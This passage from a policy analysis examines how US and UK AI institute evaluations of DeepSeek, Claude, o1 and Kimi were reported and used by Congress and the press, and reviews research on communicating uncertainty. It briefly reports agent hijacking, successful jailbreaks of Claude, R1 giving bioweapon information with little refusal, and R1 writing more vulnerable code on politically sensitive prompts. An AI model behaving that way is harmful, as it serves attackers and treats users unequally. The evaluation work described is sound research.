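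In March the two congressmen asked state governors to ban DeepSeek from state devices and networks. Their letter, which LaHood's office published as *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, argues that bans would keep sensitive government and personal information from an adversary. LaHood had held this position for almost eight months when he told Axios in October that he hoped CAISI's report would win more support for his bill. CAISI's tests did not cover where the app sends data, but they gave him a second argument, that the models themselves are unsafe.

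Congress and CAISI may have influenced each other about equally. In a letter dated 1 August 2025, senators asked Lutnick how he planned to use CAISI to investigate the harm that products built on R1 and other Chinese open models could do to Americans (Sen. Young's office, 2025). CAISI already had to study Chinese models under the AI Action Plan, so the letter probably didn't cause the evaluation. But when Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, he knew from the letter that Congress was waiting for findings about harm.

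After CAISI's evaluation, some members of Congress still argued mainly on grounds other than its findings. In December 2025, members asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other companies as Chinese military companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025). A listing depends on a company's links with the Chinese military, which CAISI's benchmarks did not measure.

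On 28 January, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to ask Lutnick's department to propose rules for Chinese AI models in the United States. He called DeepSeek a "demonstrated" cybersecurity risk but did not cite the evaluation that the department had published four months earlier. He relied instead on his committee's report, research on the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek, and tests by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

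Moolenaar doesn't explain his choice of evidence, but CrowdStrike's findings suited his case better than CAISI's. CrowdStrike's result suggests that a Chinese model may treat people differently according to their politics, while CAISI's hijacking test shows only that an attacker of any nationality could take over an agent. CrowdStrike also found R1 comparable to Western models at coding, which fit Moolenaar's argument that the chip maker Nvidia had helped DeepSeek reach the frontier. NIST's claim that DeepSeek lags would have weakened that argument.

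His letter exaggerates too. He admits that CrowdStrike could not find the cause of the pattern, yet writes that it "demonstrates" that a "PRC-controlled" AI changes its output for the party's enemies. The tests support the claim that the output changes, but "PRC-controlled" suggests an intention that CrowdStrike had not established.

The committees later turned to American companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, dated 29 April 2026, came two days before CAISI published its results for V4 Pro. Airbnb had built a customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built a model on Kimi. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, the lawmakers were worried about sharing data with Chinese companies. CAISI's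 published work was of limited help with that concern because its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking did not cover security.

### The argument for funding the American institute

Members of Congress had also proposed using the institute against Chinese competition before it evaluated DeepSeek. In May 2025, while the institute was still called US AISI, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP urged Lutnick to expand its role. They cited a "strong national security need" to understand and predict China's progress in AI, and described the release of R1 as a wake-up call.

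Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, also wanted it to last. In written answers that the U.S. Congress (2025) published after a hearing on 25 June, Jack Clark of Anthropic asked for a law making CAISI permanent so that it could test both domestic and foreign systems. In a question to him, Representative Haley Stevens recalled his testimony that R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, while American models "like Claude consistently refuse". Jailbreaks often worked on the Claude model in the joint tests of 2024, so "consistently refuse" is too strong for that model unless it refers only to plain requests.

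By April 2026, supporters of CAISI could point to the DeepSeek evaluation as an example of its work. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) testified to the House committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. He said CAISI had received only $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff, while two government documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. He suggested that Congress consider giving it $50–100 million a year.

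Mahmood cites the evaluation once, as an example of how CAISI analyses international competition, and does not repeat any of its results. His argument relies only on CAISI having produced the report, so milder wording would have served him equally well. He was also supporting a position he already held, since he and his colleagues had argued for a stronger CAISI in a report the month before.

Khanna asked Lutnick how the department would respond to the Kimi K3 finding and how it would manage the risks from Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director. One director had left four days into the job and the next had resigned after three months. Khanna's question about Kimi K3 was based directly on a published result, which makes it a stronger use of the institute's work than Mahmood's, although it was a request for information and not a decision.

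The clearest statement that the institutes' findings changed something comes from Anthropic. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company writes that both institutes tested several versions of its defence against jailbreaks before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped it strengthen its protections. This is Anthropic's own account, and it reflects well on the company. If it is accurate, the institutes helped by reporting weaknesses directly to Anthropic, so the wording of their public summaries had little to do with the changes.

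### A lead counted in months

Public debate already included several estimates, in months, of America's AI lead when CAISI put it at "about 8 months" in May 2026. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead", as quoted in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

Some arguments that the evaluation might have supported had already been made a week earlier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), written when V4 came out, Chris McGuire put the American lead at roughly seven months and presented it as evidence that chip export controls were working. He argued that closing the remaining loopholes could extend the lead to years. Jessica Brandt also cited a seven-month lead, but to argue for sanctions on companies that train their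 models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

McGuire's claim that export controls work depends on how far behind China would be without them, but the lag of seven or eight months shows only how far behind it is with them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a different hypothetical. It puts China 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. It therefore concludes that the United States could slow its own development and probably keep its lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy.

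Sacks drew the opposite conclusion from a similar number. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". His range includes CAISI's figure, and ChinaTalk's estimate is only a month or two below it. The disagreement is about what would happen to the lead if America slowed down, which CAISI did not study.

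Mahmood took his figure of seven months from Epoch AI, two weeks before CAISI published its own. He argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag, whereas distillation naturally would. A steady lag suggests that Chinese developers are following American ones. But ChinaTalk lists lawful ways to follow, such as adopting methods that American companies have already proved or reading their researchers' blog posts, so the lag alone can't show how much of China's progress comes from theft.

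Writers continued to use other figures after CAISI published its own. Khanna wrote to the department responsible for CAISI that Chinese models might be "only 3-6 months behind", without mentioning CAISI's figure of eight months. He had some reason to leave it out, because it was for V4 Pro and Kimi K3 was newer. The shorter lag also made his complaint about CAISI's missing director more urgent. In September, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported experts' views that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. It also noted that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one ranking since July. By November, Ahmed was reporting that the lag might grow to nine months as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies made distillation harder.

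Some writers thought open models' lag mattered less than their price. The Decoder reported CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model, and suggested that a "good enough" model at a low price could become more attractive than the best one. Michael Horowitz had made a similar argument for the Council on Foreign Relations, writing that Chinese models already had more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones. If so, the September 2025 claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption was by then a poor guide to Chinese open models as a group.

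In a blog post, the investor Tunguz argued that American start-ups need an American open model to build on, and he listed the 2025 DeepSeek press release among the sources in a footnote. In CAISI's scores, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on most benchmarks. That was better evidence for his argument, but NIST left the comparison out of the press release.

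## What experiments and reporting standards say about such wording

NIST wrote that DeepSeek's weaknesses "may pose a risk", and within three days Axios had reported the claim without the "may". Experiments on similar wording give some idea of whether a different sentence would have been repeated more accurately. In the experiments described here, members of the public, not officials, read climate forecasts, intelligence reports, official statistics and health news. None of the experiments used AI evaluation results.

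### Probability words

People disagree about what even common probability words mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Some organisations therefore publish a table of fixed meanings, but the tables differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, uses "likely" for any chance above 66%, while NATO uses it for 60–90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

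Budescu and colleagues tested whether such a table works by showing people eight sentences from IPCC reports and asking what numbers the probability words stood for. One group could click on a link to the table, and the other saw the numerical range in brackets after the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers' answers agreed with the IPCC's meaning 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People clicked on the link only one time in eight. The readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones, according to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* from EFSA, the EU's food safety authority.

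Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence community's rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven expressions, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". The researchers gave 924 members of the public, only 3% of them American, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

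The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made much less difference.

This suggests that the institutes should put a definition beside the term it explains. The 2024 post on Claude used the term "cybersecurity apprentice", but the definition was in the technical report. If officials click on links as rarely as Budescu's participants did, most never saw it. Adding "one to three years' experience" in brackets would have solved the problem.

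The result applies less well to "may pose a risk", because "may" isn't one of the directive's seven expressions and CAISI had not estimated a probability to put in brackets. Most of the institutes' other phrases, such as "comparable to", describe comparisons rather than probabilities. Officials who regularly read intelligence reports may also understand such wording better than the public does. However, Wintle and colleagues cite a finding that weather forecasters' interpretations varied as much as other people's when the context changed, even after training that tied phrases to numbers.

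### Admitting uncertainty

An institute might leave out margins of error for fear of seeming incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested how justified that fear is in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw a range or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

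The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. Each result is the difference, in standard deviations, from the group that saw only the estimate. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Effect on readers | Range in figures | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
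| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

When a number came with a numerical range, people trusted the number slightly less and its source hardly less. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust in both by more. The warning about "smaller differences" in the 2024 posts was a vague caveat of this kind. If these results apply to AI scores, the institutes chose the form of caveat that gives readers the least information and reduces their trust the most.

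van der Bles and colleagues also tried adding a single word. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" found the number no more uncertain than readers who saw the bare figure. The word "about" in CAISI's "about 8 months" probably does little either, so Digital Watch may not have misled many people by dropping it from a headline. A range such as "7 to 9 months" would have been more noticeable, if CAISI had calculated one.

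When the researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. An official who saw error bars of 8 points might therefore not realise that they cast doubt on a 10-point lead but not on a 33-point one. The institutes would need to also state the conclusion in plain words, for example that a gap is too small to show which model is better.

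In the field experiment, 1,531 BBC readers saw a real article on unemployment, with or without a range beside the main figure. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it just as much. In another experiment, which used migration figures, people who disliked immigration reacted to the range in much the same way as people who favoured immigration, which is mildly encouraging for a subject as political as Chinese AI.

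*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a less reassuring study, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. But van der Bles and colleagues point out that a loss of trust in the number itself can be appropriate. Readers ought to put less trust in the ranking of two models when their scores differ by one task.

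### From press release to news story

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration in the news begins, using 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, the original journal articles and 668 news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. Each of three kinds of exaggeration appeared in between 33% and 40% of the press releases.

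| Kind of exaggeration | News exaggerated when the press release was | News exaggerated when the press release was not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% | 56 |

In the last row, the news exaggerated in 86% of cases when the press release had exaggerated and in 10% when it had not. That makes exaggeration about nine times as common, a difference of 76 percentage points, yet the odds ratio is 56. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the odds ratio could not work out the two rates. Sumner and colleagues print the rates beside the ratios, which NIST did not do for agent hijacking.

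The study is consistent with coverage of the DeepSeek findings, in which several reporters followed the headline and the Commerce Secretary's quotation. But it is observational, and press officers and journalists may both be tempted to exaggerate some discoveries. If so, toning down the press release would change news stories less than the table suggests. Even when the press release was accurate, 10–18% of news stories exaggerated.

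Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. The offices sent in 312 press releases before publication. For some, the researchers suggested matching the main claims to the evidence, for example by changing "drinking wine increases cancer risk" to "drinking wine may increase cancer risk" when the study had only found a correlation. For others, they suggested adding an explicit caveat, such as that the study could not establish cause. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of wording. The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories without knowing which suggestions each press release had received.

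The randomised comparison found small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better claims and 52% when they had not. The differences for the main claims in the text (62% against 60%) and for caveats (15% against 10%) were not statistically significant. One reason is that many press officers in the control group had already started writing more cautiously, so the groups hardly differed.

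The effects look much larger when news stories are compared by what the press releases actually said, but this comparison is no longer randomised. For studies that had found only correlations, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim if the press release did, compared with 34% if it did not, a difference of 30 percentage points. A separate caveat appeared in 20% of news stories if the press release contained one and in about 1% otherwise, a difference of about 19 points.

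This is a reason to prefer UK AISI's later phrase "simulated, hardened enterprise network", which includes the caveat, to the separate caveats in the 2024 posts.

Neither study found that cautious wording reduced news coverage. In the trial, 55% of press releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more cautious claims. Congress was already asking about DeepSeek, so an agency reporting on it probably had even less need to exaggerate to get attention.

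The press releases in both studies came from universities, journals and research funders. NIST's release quoted a cabinet member, whose words are newsworthy in themselves. NIST staff could choose between "may pose" and "poses", but they probably had little influence over the cabinet member's phrase "dangerous and shortsighted". More careful wording elsewhere might not have changed the headlines much.

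### Guidance for evaluators

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. Their results differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the US test. The teams compared their code and found differences in how the software extracted answers and in how long the model's responses could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

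On a reading test, the US institute scored the model at 82.7% and the UK institute at 73.3%. The gap this time came from different instructions rather than a mistake. The US institute's were more detailed and asked the model to reason step by step. The margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the instructions changed the score by more than 9 points, almost as much as o1's lead in hacking. Testing every model the same way avoids part of this problem when an institute compares them, but a margin of error is of limited use unless the evaluator also describes the test conditions.

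CAISI has since drafted general guidance, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers too, since regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluations. Ministers and journalists arguably do too.

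NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates two meanings of a score. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the specific questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The usual standard error, s/√N, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because a benchmark's questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary between runs.

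One model can therefore be significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better at that kind of task in general. The institutes' statement that o1 "strictly outperformed all reference models" is about benchmark accuracy, but a reader who wants to know whether o1 is better at hacking needs generalized accuracy. NIST advises evaluators to state which one they mean.

NIST also recommends separating differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50% on single attempts. By Pass@10, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores

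$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

An attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second model. A company that needs the right result on one attempt might prefer the first model, since it can learn which tasks to avoid. A percentage reported without the number of attempts could describe either model.

The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It published its own advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The paper tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. It also advises them to report intervals, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and explain how they combined repeated attempts.

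The network also considers preregistration best practice. This means agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before the evaluators get the model. Preregistering their wording would have made the institutes decide in advance how close two scores had to be to count as "comparable". It would also make it harder to describe results more gently for a friendly company or more harshly for a foreign one.

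The network's document leaves out much of what matters most for the Claude, o1 and DeepSeek evaluations. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of safeguards and agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It gives no guidance on when an institute that has measured a twelvefold difference in hijacking should mention national security. In August 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, which may eventually help fill these gaps.

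The nearest existing rule for such statements is the intelligence directive, which does not apply to CAISI. An analyst following it could not write "may pose a risk" and would have to choose an expression tied to a numerical probability, such as "unlikely" or "very likely". CAISI would then have to consider how probable the harm is. But Wintle and colleagues note that critics of numerical probabilities warn of an "illusion of rigor", and that warning would be justified here because CAISI had measured only one of the steps that lead to harm. CAISI would have been more honest to write that the tests did not measure the risk to national security.

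### Five things to put in the sentence

The experiments and the guidance together suggest a short checklist for any published finding.

| Item | What to tell the reader |
|---|---|
| Tasks | What kind of tasks they were and how many |
| Interval | The range of uncertainty, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain |
| Comparator | Which model the comparison is with, and its score |
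| Conditions | The version tested, the number of attempts and anything unusual about the set-up |
| Harm | What the test leaves unknown about harm in the real world |

All five should be close to the claim. In their news studies, Sumner and Adams took a story's main claim from its headline and first two sentences, because journalists put it there. Each rewritten finding below therefore has two sentences. The 95% intervals are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, so they describe generalized accuracy.

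In the post on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the model solved 36% of tasks at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best reference model. The finding lacks all five items except the comparator's score. It could have read:

> Two versions of Claude had ten attempts at each of 14 security puzzles that our reviewers thought would require a person with one to three years' experience. The pre-release version solved 5 (36%, with a 95% interval of 13–65%) and the previous version solved 4, a difference too small to show that either is better. The puzzles involved little of the planning and concealment of a real attack, so they do not show whether Claude could carry one out.

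In the post on o1, the institutes gave its score on public hacking tasks as 45%, against 35% for the best reference model. That finding needs the names of the other models and a warning about chance:

> A pre-release version of o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks from public competitions in at least one of ten attempts (45%, with a 95% interval of 29–62%). The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14, a difference that could be due to chance. This version of o1 made errors when using our tools and might do better with different ones. We did not measure how much it would help a real attacker.

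For DeepSeek, NIST wrote that the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates and the number of questions, which TechRepublic and i-HLS reported, make a fuller version possible:

> When we asked 190 questions in Chinese about Chinese history and politics, 12% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers contained misleading party narratives (95% interval about 8–18%), compared with 2–3% for American models. In English, the figure for V3.1 was 5%. We ran the model on our own computers, not through DeepSeek's app, and did not test whether such answers change readers' opinions.

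The interval assumes one answer per question, and NIST would still have to name the American models.

Each rewritten finding has more than 60 words, which is too long for a headline or a list that a busy official will skim. An institute that needed a shorter version could first cut the details of the set-up, while keeping the counts and saying which models are being compared. For example, "o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks; the best earlier models solved 14" is short enough for a headline and hard to exaggerate.

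NIST's press release says DeepSeek agents were "12 times more likely" to obey an attacker but doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't restate the finding in absolute terms. Only CAISI's technical report could supply those rates.
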